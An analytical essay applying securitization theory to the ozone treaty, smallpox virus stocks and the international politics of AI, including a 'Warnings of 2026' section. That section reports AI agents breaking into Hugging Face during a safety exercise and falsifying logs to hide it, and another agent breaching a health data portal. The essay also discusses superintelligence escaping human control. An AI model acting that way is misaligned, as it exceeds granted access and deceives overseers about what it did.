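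Cheating on the ozone treaty is also easier to catch than cheating on disarmament. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The scientists could detect the problem without entering a Chinese factory, whereas the 1946 plans for atomic control would have required foreigners inside Soviet plants.

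### The virus in the freezer

The superpowers found it harder to cooperate over the smallpox virus itself. WHO had defined eradication as the end of the illness, so laboratories could still keep the virus in their freezers. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. Her mother also caught it but survived. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, from the official history, calls laboratory stocks the most obvious source of a future infection. Laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up after WHO pressed them to, and by 1984 only one American and one Soviet laboratory officially kept the virus. Russia later moved its stock from Moscow to Siberia.

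The Assembly planned to have these last samples destroyed in June 1999. But by then defectors had revealed that the Soviet military had been turning smallpox into a weapon while the health ministry was giving away vaccine. The United States feared that Russia or another country might have a secret supply, and in April 1999 President Bill Clinton decided to keep the American samples. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) had found that researchers would need live virus to develop antiviral drugs. Lev Sandakhchiev, who ran the Siberian institute that keeps Russia's stock, also argued against haste. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, he recalled that the pressure to destroy the samples had come partly from a wish to build confidence between the superpowers.

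The Assembly postponed the matter again in 2011. An American health official told reporters, "We're very satisfied," according to The Moscow Times (2011). The United States and Russia took the same position, which many countries without samples opposed.

The countries that want the known smallpox samples destroyed have a good argument, since every stock can leak. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. But destroying the known samples would not reveal hidden ones, and someone might be able to recreate the virus. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. If someone could do the same with smallpox, destroying the samples would give less lasting protection than it once would have. Governments would also have less reason to keep them, because scientists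 could recreate the virus if they needed it.

The clearest securitization of smallpox came in December 2002, when nobody had caught the disease for 24 years. President George W. Bush was preparing for war with Iraq and worried about a biological attack. He ordered vaccination for about half a million American troops and asked a similar number of health workers to volunteer for it, but only about 40,000 civilians did.

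## Whether artificial intelligence will repeat the pattern

Nathan Sears's third case study, on artificial intelligence, begins in 2014. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far more capable than people might escape human control, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The case was still unresolved when Sears defended his dissertation in October 2022, so what governments have done since then can be used to test his theory.

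### Two accounts of the same technology

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. That November, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that such systems could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China and the United States signed, but Russia did not. The governments that signed promised research and more meetings but accepted no limits on what anyone could build.

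Chinese and Western scientists also met in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, much as physicists had at Pugwash. In a statement quoted in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and called for an international system of governance.

Meanwhile, governments had begun to describe AI as something to compete for. In 2017 China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called the technology a new focus of international competition. The same year, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. President Donald Trump's 2019 order on AI included a plan to protect the American advantage, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended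 building artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

Companies had to obey the chip rules, while the Bletchley Declaration obliged nobody to do anything in particular.

### Aschenbrenner and the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for national advantage in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to match human researchers within a few years and then speed up its own improvement. The resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. He concluded that the American government would have to take charge of developing it, in a program he called "the Project", and keep the program's secrets from China.

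A critic who applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to a danger to humanity, while three are about an "existential race" with China. The critic concluded that Aschenbrenner had treated the nation as the thing to be protected and a rival state as the threat, the combination that Sears blamed for earlier failures.

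Word counts can show what a writer emphasizes, but an essay written to persuade American officials will naturally mention national security often. The critic's other arguments are stronger because they concern what would happen if officials believed the essay.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of a year or two so that it could slow down when the work became most dangerous. The critic doubted that anyone would slow down. Officials who had justified the Project by saying that survival depended on winning would find it hard to announce that it was safe to wait. Work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany was no longer a serious competitor. A rival that believed Aschenbrenner's military forecast would also have a reason to attack before the Project succeeded, much as *The Manhattan Trap* later argued.

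The critic also objected that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause in a few words, arguing that if superintelligence required an enormous government program, governments could avoid it by declining to fund the program. This argument is weaker now because private investors turned out to be willing to pay.

Some readers defended Aschenbrenner. One replied that the critic had shown only that a national race was not inevitable, not that cooperation with China would work. Another pointed out that Aschenbrenner thought researchers could learn to control superintelligence within months if they had a sufficient lead. If he is right, getting ahead early gives researchers the time they need to make it safe, but if the problem takes decades, a two-year lead helps little and the race only brings the danger closer.

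A third reader asked what governments could still do if they would accept neither a pause nor a treaty. The critic answered that they could still use ordinary regulation, such as technical standards, tests of new models and legal duties for companies, but that a race between nations would damage those too. This answer is reasonable, although the critic thereby concedes that governments might never treat AI as an emergency for humanity.

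### Threatening to sabotage a superintelligence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, that would use national rivalry to encourage restraint. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company with a large defense contract. They modeled the plan on mutually assured destruction. If one great power came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, the others would sabotage the project, first with hidden cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centers. The threat of sabotage would deter every government from trying to build such an AI.

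The plan does not require states to care about humanity or trust each other. In the earlier example of two racing states, a reliable threat of sabotage would remove both the gain of 30 from racing alone and the loss of 100 from being left behind. Each state would then do better to hold back, regardless of what it expected the other to do.

But sabotage may not work reliably. The rival has to notice the project in time and damage it without starting a larger war. It also has to decide how advanced an AI system must be to justify sabotage, and from outside, training a dangerous system may look like training a better office assistant. The threat of sabotage would also do little good if the great powers advanced side by side, with none far enough ahead to provoke an attack, until one of them lost control of its AI.

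In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, the policy writer Anton Leicht disputed the plan's assumption that security agencies were bound to take over AI. The Pentagon's AI contracts were still small, and Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely as a civilian project. Beijing was treating its AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers. Commercial customers and investors were already paying for progress, so governments had less reason to take over AI development than they had with the atomic bomb, which nobody would have built for profit.

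Leicht thought that people predicted a takeover partly because they would benefit from one. Large developers could gain protection from competition through government contracts that newcomers would struggle to win. Defense firms would get more business. Safety advocates might win support from Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product but were willing to secure a strategic one. Once enough influential people make the prediction, others rewrite their own proposals in the language of security, and the prediction starts to come true. He also warned that the change would be hard to reverse, because secrecy would shut out critics and people would come to depend on the contracts.

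The American government has become much more involved since Leicht wrote. By December 2026 the White House had a "Super Intelligence Force" that set deadlines for AI developers. A Senate bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a formal version of what the administration already does. But private companies still build the models, and the government has not created anything like the Project. Leicht's evidence is out of date, but later events do not refute his claim that people could still influence the outcome.

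### What officials and scientists emphasize

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* sorts passages from 25 American statements under thirty headings, such as "adversary" and "regulation", to try to measure the difference between the rival accounts. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 20 percent of the coded passages concerned regulation and under 2 percent militarization. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, about 3 percent concerned regulation and 11 percent militarization, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Scientists and technical organizations mostly made humanity the referent object, though Aschenbrenner was an exception.

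These percentages partly reflect what each author had been asked to write about. The highest figure for militarization, nearly 44 percent, comes from a paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, whose job is to inform legislators, not to campaign for weapons. The researchers think an institution's duties help explain its language. They also suspected that the party in power mattered, but found that one of Trump's orders from 2020 leaned toward the language of risk rather than threat.

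Their more important argument is that measures a country takes out of fear for its own security sometimes protect everyone. If Washington ordered companies to guard their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI, to stop China from copying them, the same protections would keep the weights from terrorists. A government that feared an AI-designed virus at home might make DNA sellers check their orders, which would make other countries safer too.

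This usefully corrects Sears, who paired each referent object with a particular threat. An official can care only about the nation and still see AI as the danger. The threat officials perceive may therefore matter more than whom they want to protect.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents were built with OpenAI's models and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

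By then, people inside the industry were asking for a slower pace. In July, AI employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI progress had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. On 23 September, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council. That day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI. Barrett (2026) reported both the bill and the executives' appeal to the UN in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

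Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said it must always remain under human control. Their governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's term for AI in general, and Beijing called it AI. The two governments made no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

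On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, and no court could enforce it. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and never to let AI launch a major operation by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Three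 days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Like Bernard Baruch in 1946, he combined a plea for humanity with a warning about rivals in one text. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes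 relative to people". Two days later Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency that threatened the future of humanity, according to Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026).

| 2026 | Who spoke or acted | What needed protecting | Binding result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and November | Amodei, in two essays | Human control of AI, and democracies' lead over authoritarian states | None |
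| 23 September | Altman and Amodei, at the Security Council | Everyone | None reported |
| 25 September | The American and Chinese governments | Both countries, from AI incidents | None; further talks and a plan for a channel |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies | Unclear; the accord concerned the companies' own controls | None; the accord was voluntary |
| 16 November | The US Commerce Department | The American lead | Tighter chip restrictions |
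| 19 November | Trump and Xi | Human control of major military decisions | None; the understanding was unwritten |
| 23 September and 2 December | Sanders | The economy, society and humanity | None; he plans to revive his bill in January |

The only new binding rules in the table protect a national lead. Other AI laws exist, including the European Union's AI Act and several American state laws, but legislators passed them as ordinary regulation. Three serious bills in Congress would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, but none has passed.

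The audience in the United States may be changing faster than the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. This could become the formal support that the nuclear freeze campaign never obtained. But the poll combined AI with data centers, and voters angry about a noisy data center or a higher electricity bill do not necessarily accept that AI threatens human survival.

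### Reasons to expect another failure

All three of Sears's conditions currently favor the national narrative. The first is an unstable distribution of power. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze would keep China in second place, while continued racing might let it overtake the United States. Each government can therefore suspect that the other wants a pause only when the pause would work to that rival's advantage.

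Sears's other conditions were the influence of domestic actors and the beliefs of leaders. Bessent, who negotiates with China on AI, says that American companies must "continue at the frontier" because the best defense against dangerous Chinese models is a better American one. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi after Shenzhen, then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He has also called the technology "almost completely good", and a leader who believes that is unlikely to make large concessions for protection against it.

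Sears's theory therefore predicts failure, and so far it has been right. This only mildly supports the theory, since a realist who ignored narratives would have predicted the same thing.

Money is another obstacle, which fits the lock-in view. Trump told a reporter that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Companies and investors have come to depend on rapid AI progress while governments are still arguing about how dangerous it is. When the ozone treaty phased out CFCs, their producers could sell substitutes, but a company that has promised investors superintelligence has no obvious substitute to offer.

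AI also has obvious military uses, whereas American officials had decided they did not need biological weapons. The day after the White House accord, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

Governments may not even agree on what the threat is. An associate professor at Tsinghua University argues in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) that defining the risk has become part of the competition. In his account, Americans stress existential danger from the most advanced models, which makes American companies indispensable to any solution. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthiness, where they have regulatory experience. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western control of the subject. He would let different systems of governance compete instead of seeking a single agreement.

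His description of the United States fits its AI companies better than its president. Competing systems are a good way to learn only if failures stay local. If one country's experiment could release an AI that nobody can stop, the others would not have time to learn from the mistake. But he is right that AI has no universally accepted measure of danger comparable to a blast radius or an ozone measurement, which makes it easy for a government to dismiss a rival's warning as self-interested.

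### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The people who make the technology are also warning against it. DuPont spent years disputing that CFCs did any harm, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement while their products were still new. A warning is harder for officials to dismiss when it comes from someone who could lose money if people believe it.

The companies may also gain from rules, as Leicht suspected. Altman and Brockman argue for shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. American CFC producers similarly wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits as they did, which helped to produce an ozone treaty. The AI companies' warning could therefore still be useful even if their motive is selfish.

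The companies' own restraint shows how little they can do alone. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve successors. Amodei's proposed law would make everyone wait at least 60 days. A company that waited that long by itself would presumably lose ground to those that did not.

Few organizations can build the most advanced AI, and they need scarce chips and very large data centers. This resembles 1946, when the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants hoped to control atomic weapons by owning the uranium mines. Washington already restricts chip sales to hold China back, and governments could use similar controls to enforce a limit on everybody. But the existing controls have gaps. A Singapore-based data center company is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and the Commerce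 Department has had to extend its rules to rented computers. The number of capable models is also growing. On 1 December Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone can download and modify, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies.

AI incidents have happened early and in public. The break-in at Hugging Face did much less damage than the Chernobyl accident, which quickly led to new treaties, but it gave American and Chinese officials something specific to discuss. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA, thinks an agent's unauthorized access to websites would be a likely reason to use the new channel. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report such events, and then agree on how serious an event must be before they tell the other side.

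An incident can also strengthen the national narrative. Bessent blames AI-based attacks on Chinese models and concludes that America must stay ahead. If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital by accident, some officials would want to call Beijing and others would want to speed up the American program.

The largest difference from nuclear weapons may be that a superintelligence could escape human control and threaten the country that built it. Wang, who helped write the sabotage plan and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. If governments believed him, they might conclude, as Nixon's advisers did about biological weapons, that superintelligence is too unpredictable to be of much use as a weapon.

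Governments do not yet seem to believe that whoever builds superintelligence would lose control of it. Aschenbrenner expected researchers to solve the problem of control in months, and Amodei also thinks that people can build AI safely. If they are right, superintelligence is worth racing for, and the prospect of losing control will not stop anyone. The case for expecting a different outcome this time therefore depends heavily on whether people can control superintelligence, which is a technical question. A convincing demonstration that current methods of control fail on stronger systems might do more to help Washington and Beijing agree than another open letter, because it would make winning the race less valuable. A convincing method of control could make the race more attractive.

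The presidents' unwritten understanding about military decisions already reflects a little of this logic, since neither leader wants a machine to start a war for him. But realists can easily explain the understanding, because each leader can promise to keep a human involved without giving up any AI system.

### Evidence that would settle more

Some developments would suggest that AI is following the path of the atomic bomb. One would be a law that restricts commercial AI but exempts military and intelligence projects, moving the most dangerous work to where the fewest people can see it. Another would be the incident channel going unused during a dispute over chips, or carrying only accusations. A third would be Anthropic abandoning its waiting period because a competitor had released a stronger model, which would show commercial rivalry having the effect Sears expected from rivalry between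 states.

Either government would provide evidence against the pattern by telling the other about a serious failure of its own AI before anyone else discovered it. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding would also be evidence if it defined what counts as a major military action and gave each side some way to check compliance. The strongest evidence would be Washington or Beijing stopping its own leading company from training a more powerful system while the other country's companies could still do so.

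A joint American and Chinese effort to keep advanced AI away from terrorists or smaller countries would be harder to interpret. It might make everyone safer, but like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would place the greatest burden on those without the technology.

The order of events will also help explain any American decision to limit AI. If the United States accepts limits only after China has caught up or investors have lost their money, changed interests would be enough to explain the decision. If it accepts them soon after a serious accident or a new finding about controlling AI, while it is still ahead and making money, historians would have good evidence that it feared the technology more than it feared China.

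## Whether those who warn of extinction should seek securitization

A scientist who thinks a new technology could kill everyone has to decide whom to tell and what to ask for. She can demand emergency action on behalf of humanity, or warn the defense ministry that the nation is in danger. She can also ask regulators for stricter rules, or try to reduce the rivalry that makes governments want the technology. A warning that helps one of these efforts can harm another. For example, generals who hear how powerful a weapon would be may want it.

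### The case for an emergency

Nathan Sears proposed "existential security" in a 2020 article because he thought governments lacked a suitable security policy for human-made threats that could bring down civilization or cause human extinction. National security protects the state, while human security, an idea the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and disease. Sears argued that neither was adequate, and that treating a danger to humanity as a national matter could make it worse. Existential security would protect humankind. According to one summary of the article, it relies on mutual restraint and resilience, plans across generations, and leaves the work to states and global institutions.

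Hobson and Corry think Sears chose the language of security, rather than asking only for better regulation, because it could make politicians treat these dangers as more important and urgent. The history of smallpox suggests that security language can have this effect. The eradication campaign was always short of money, but when President George W. Bush treated smallpox as a security threat in 2002, he could order mass vaccination even though nobody had the disease.

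Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, has tried to establish when an emergency is morally justified. Her just securitization theory adapts the principles that philosophers use to judge wars. In brief, and partly as she restates them in her *Symposium introduction*, a government may securitize an issue only if it meets these conditions:

1. *Just cause.* There is a real threat to the existence of something that deserves protection.
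2. *Right intention.* The government sincerely means to protect what it says it is protecting.
3. *Proportionality.* The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and only the protection named in the just cause counts as a good. A government cannot add the jobs in its missile factories.
4. *Chance of success.* Securitization is more likely to remove the threat than less harmful alternatives are.

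The measures must also be aimed at the threat itself.

When the threat is extinction, proportionality rules out very little. With about eight billion people alive, an emergency program that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would save eight million lives on average, so it could count as proportionate even if it killed a million people. If it lowered the chance by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and killing a million people for that would be monstrous. Nobody can measure the difference between those two reductions. Comparing the program with its alternatives is a stricter test. Governments ended smallpox and phased out CFCs mostly by ordinary means, so anyone who wanted an emergency in those cases would have had to show that it would work better.

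Floyd also thinks securitization can be a duty. In *When is securitization morally required*, a chapter of her 2024 book *The Duty to Secure*, she argues that the duty arises only after plausible, less harmful alternatives have failed. Until then a government may be permitted to securitize but does not have to.

Floyd's condition that alternatives have failed is awkward for extinction, since nobody can try something else afterwards. But an alternative can fail long before a catastrophe. Negotiations on the atomic bomb broke down in 1946, almost three years before a second country had one. On a sensible reading of Floyd, "failed" would mean that the danger was not falling. It is unclear how many years of disappointing talks are enough to show that.

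Someone who warns of extinction usually cannot complete a securitization alone. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd distinguishes rhetorical securitization, in which an audience accepts a warning, from full securitization, which also requires the speaker, or someone under the speaker's power, to change behavior. Unlike a president, a physicist cannot order that change and may not like the emergency measures others adopt.

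### The case for ordinary politics

The Copenhagen School generally prefers desecuritization in the long run. Lene Hansen explains why in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011). In ordinary politics, people can argue about a problem and change their minds. An audience that accepts a claim of emergency does so largely on trust, and the government may then withhold the information people would need to reconsider. Americans could not debate whether to use the atomic bomb in 1945, for example, because hardly any of them knew it existed.

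Ole Wæver does not think desecuritization is always right. In a passage Hansen quotes, he accepts that responsible people will occasionally securitize "in order to block the worst". Extinction presumably counts as "the worst", so his position does not rule out the securitization Sears wanted. But he thinks no universal principle can identify those occasions, and that whoever declares an emergency must take responsibility for the choice.

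Hobson and Corry object to the appeal to humanity as well as to the emergency. They point out that people have long fought over who counts as human, and that Europeans excluded others as "savages". Even when everyone is included, speaking of a single humanity can hide that some people create most of a danger while others suffer most of the harm. Whoever defines humanity's interest also gains the power to decide what protecting it requires. Hobson and Corry therefore fear that existential security will become "the practices of a global security elite" working through existing international hierarchies.

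Hobson and Corry do not accuse Sears of wanting this, but they doubt his assumption that the logic of security stays the same whether it protects a state or a species. The modern idea of security took shape around 1940, as ministries of war gave way to institutions of national security, and it divides the world into "us" and "them". If people apply it unchanged to the planet, they may carry over those habits. But Hobson and Corry credit Sears with forcing scholars to ask what security should mean when a danger crosses every border.

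### Four ways out of an emergency

Hansen identifies four forms of desecuritization, and not all of them make people safer. She discusses détente and Mikhail Gorbachev's diplomacy. The other nuclear examples in the table apply her definitions to events she does not cover.

| Form | What happens | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Change through stabilization | Rivals accept each other's position and argue about less than survival, but the conflict continues | During détente, the superpowers limited missile defenses, which meant accepting each other's ability to retaliate |
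| Replacement | One threat leaves the security agenda and another takes its place | After the Cold War, American officials worried less about Russia's arsenal and more about "rogue states" and terrorists |
| Rearticulation | The parties settle what divided them and handle the rest through ordinary politics | Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear competition and in 1991 created a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities |
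| Silencing | An issue drops out of sight although some people are still unsafe | After tests moved underground, fallout faded from politics, and Americans downwind of the Nevada tests waited until 1990 for Congress to offer compensation |

Nobody can desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement is still about threats. The parties have to start treating each other differently. Hansen adds that a securitization is especially hard to undo once it is so routine that officials no longer have to defend it. Even rearticulation is never final, since politicians can revive an old quarrel. Gorbachev recast the whole conflict between East and West, but tens of thousands of warheads remained after his government fell. The hostility between the two sides has since returned.

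Lewis-Jones uses these forms to explain why disarmament campaigns have failed. He sees their efforts to devalue nuclear weapons as attempted rearticulation that leaves fear of the rival in place. A government can attend disarmament conferences while telling its voters that only its warheads protect them from Russia. Lewis-Jones notes that Nick Ritchie, who has argued for devaluing the weapons, concedes that they could lose much of their value and still seem legitimate for extreme emergencies.

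Lewis-Jones therefore wants a stronger fear for the species to replace fear of the rival. He distinguishes physical threats to a group's existence from symbolic ones. The attacks of September 2001 killed thousands of people and struck at symbols of American power, but could not have destroyed the American nation, whereas a nuclear winter could destroy many nations. He thinks deterrence leads governments to confuse the two kinds of threat, and more so as hostility deepens. One of his examples is the Latvian president's declaration "Russia delenda est", which echoes the Roman senator Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage.

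Lewis-Jones is right that making a weapon unpopular does not make a government less afraid of its enemy. But the Doomsday Clock and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto show that the campaigns have hardly neglected humanity. The deepest cuts to nuclear arsenals came when American and Soviet leaders feared nuclear war and were also becoming less afraid of each other. Lewis-Jones partly accepts this, since he doubts that states will abandon deterrence while they keep presenting their rivals as threats. His later proposal of "common security", seeking security with an adversary instead of against it, looks more promising than trying to make the fear of nuclear war outweigh the fear of an enemy.

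### Whether an appeal to humanity can stay one

Sears's critics have historical reasons to worry. Bernard Baruch in 1946, the Pentagon in 1985 and Dario Amodei in 2026 all acknowledged a danger to everyone, but concluded that their own side had to stay ahead or keep its weapons. Reagan and Gorbachev are the main exception among the great powers.

In his 2025 article, Lewis-Jones goes further than the critics and argues that existential security can succeed only if states present it as being in their own national interest. An appeal to national interest can still lead to restraint. Nixon's advisers argued that the United States did not need biological weapons, and he gave them up. General Groves also appealed to the national interest, but he argued that the country needed to stay ahead of others in atomic weapons. People who warn of extinction should perhaps worry less about appealing to national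 interest than about giving officials a rival to beat.

Wæver suggests that fear can unite people without a foreign enemy. He argues that European governments after 1945 came to treat their own continent's past as the threat, which made them less likely to see one another as threats. Nuclear states could in principle treat the Cuban missile crisis the same way. The effect would probably be weaker, because Europeans remembered actual wars and the people they had lost in them, whereas the crisis did not become a war.

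### How long the danger can wait

Ordinary politics is slow even when it works. Smallpox disappeared nineteen years after the Soviet Union proposed eradicating it, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after scientists first warned about CFCs. Smallpox killed millions of people in the meantime, but neither delay made success impossible. If humans could lose control of AI within a few years, as some AI developers fear, governments may not have that long.

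Declaring an emergency does not always speed up action, since most climate emergency declarations gave officials no new powers. The choice between an emergency and ordinary politics therefore depends on each approach's chance of success as well as its speed. In an invented example, ordinary politics has a 60 percent chance of removing a danger after fifteen years, while an emergency has a 20 percent chance of removing it after three. If the chosen approach fails, the danger stays as it was.

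| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe in 30 years with ordinary politics | Chance with an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 19% | 21% |
| 10 percent | 86% | 82% |

At the lower risk, ordinary politics is better because its higher chance of success outweighs the delay. At the higher risk, most of the harm is likely to come before ordinary politics can finish, so the emergency is slightly better even though it usually fails. An emergency that also provoked a rival to speed up would look worse in both rows.

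So people can agree that extinction is possible and still disagree about strategy. Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years has a much better reason to seek emergency measures than someone who expects it in thirty, though both have reason to start the ordinary work now.

### Who decides what survival requires

Hobson and Corry's fear that powerful states will decide for everyone fits the record of nuclear politics. The Non-Proliferation Treaty put most of its burdens on states without the bomb. Lewis-Jones admits that the Security Council would at first look like a global hegemon if it took control of the world's thermonuclear weapons, as he suggests. India raised a similar objection to the climate resolution in 2021.

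Hobson and Corry give a good reason to be careful about who speaks for humanity, but their criticism applies at least as much to leaving matters to national governments. The nine nuclear-armed governments have ignored the treaty that bans their weapons. A farmer in Kenya could starve in a nuclear winter after a war between countries whose leaders he could not vote for.

The ozone treaty dealt with the problem better. Since 1990, a vote to speed up the cuts has required two-thirds of those voting, including majorities of both the richer and the poorer members. Poorer countries had some power to obtain such terms because the treaty could not work without China and India. Most countries have nothing comparable to withhold from the governments that control nuclear weapons or advanced AI, so their inclusion would depend much more on those governments' goodwill.

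### Whether the threat must be real

In *Just Initiation of Securitization* (2019), Floyd argues that only objective existential threats can justify exceptional measures. Wæver holds that no objective fact about a threat can settle whether to securitize it. They disagree less than it seems, because Wæver does not deny that physical dangers are real, and Floyd requires several conditions besides a real threat. The case of nuclear winter supports both views, since Carl Sagan and the Pentagon agreed that it was possible but drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

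Floyd's requirement is still useful, because governments can cause great harm by acting on a threat that does not exist. Fear of Iraqi biological weapons helped to justify both Bush's vaccination program and the 2003 invasion, and Iraq turned out to have no stockpile of them. But people who accept the requirement can still disagree about which threats meet it. Floyd, Loader and colleagues debated her theory in *The morality of security*, where Jessica Wolfendale discussed white supremacy as an existential threat, though many governments would not have counted it as one.

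Claims about human extinction are particularly hard to verify because it has never happened, so they rest on models and analogies. A practical test of such a claim is whether scientists in rival countries can check the evidence. Instruments all over the world could measure ozone. American and Soviet researchers each modeled nuclear winter, which made it harder for Moscow to dismiss the idea as an American trick. But much of the evidence about dangerous AI comes from private companies testing their own systems. Tests that Chinese and American scientists could both repeat would give each government less reason to suspect the other's warning, though they would not make the danger certain.

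### The strategies compared

| Strategy | What it needs | Best precedent | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitize humanity | Leaders of the main powers who fear the danger more than one another | The American and Soviet missile treaty of 1987, though rivalry was also easing | Governments adopt the language and keep the national policy, as in 1946 |
| Use national security | Officials who think restraint serves their own country | Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons | Officials decide that the country must get the technology first |
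| Govern as risk | Time, an affordable remedy and regulators who can say no | The phase-out of CFCs | Committees and reports take the place of action, or the danger arrives first |
| Desecuritize the rivalry | Leaders on both sides who will accept each other's position | The nuclear agreement between Argentina and Brazil | Relations improve but the weapons remain, and hostility returns |

Some of the precedents are more encouraging than others. Argentina and Brazil had never built a bomb, so they had less to give up than a nuclear power would. Nixon renounced weapons his advisers considered nearly useless. The missile treaty most resembles the hardest cases, since two hostile powers destroyed weapons they had considered valuable, but it covered only a small part of their arsenals.

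Some of these strategies combine easily. A government can license laboratories or test AI models as a matter of ordinary risk management whether its relations with other countries are good or bad. Fear for humanity and an easing of rivalry reinforced each other in the late 1980s. It is harder to seek support from defense officials while trying to ease the rivalry, because many of those officials are responsible for preparing to fight the rival.

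Floyd holds that calling for an emergency becomes a duty only after people have tried less harmful alternatives. There is a practical reason for this order as well as a moral one, because a failed warning can damage the speaker's authority, as Sagan's prediction about the Kuwaiti oil fires did. Scientists who go to regulators first can still call for an emergency if the regulators fail to act. If they start by calling for an emergency and get the date wrong, regulators may stop listening to them.
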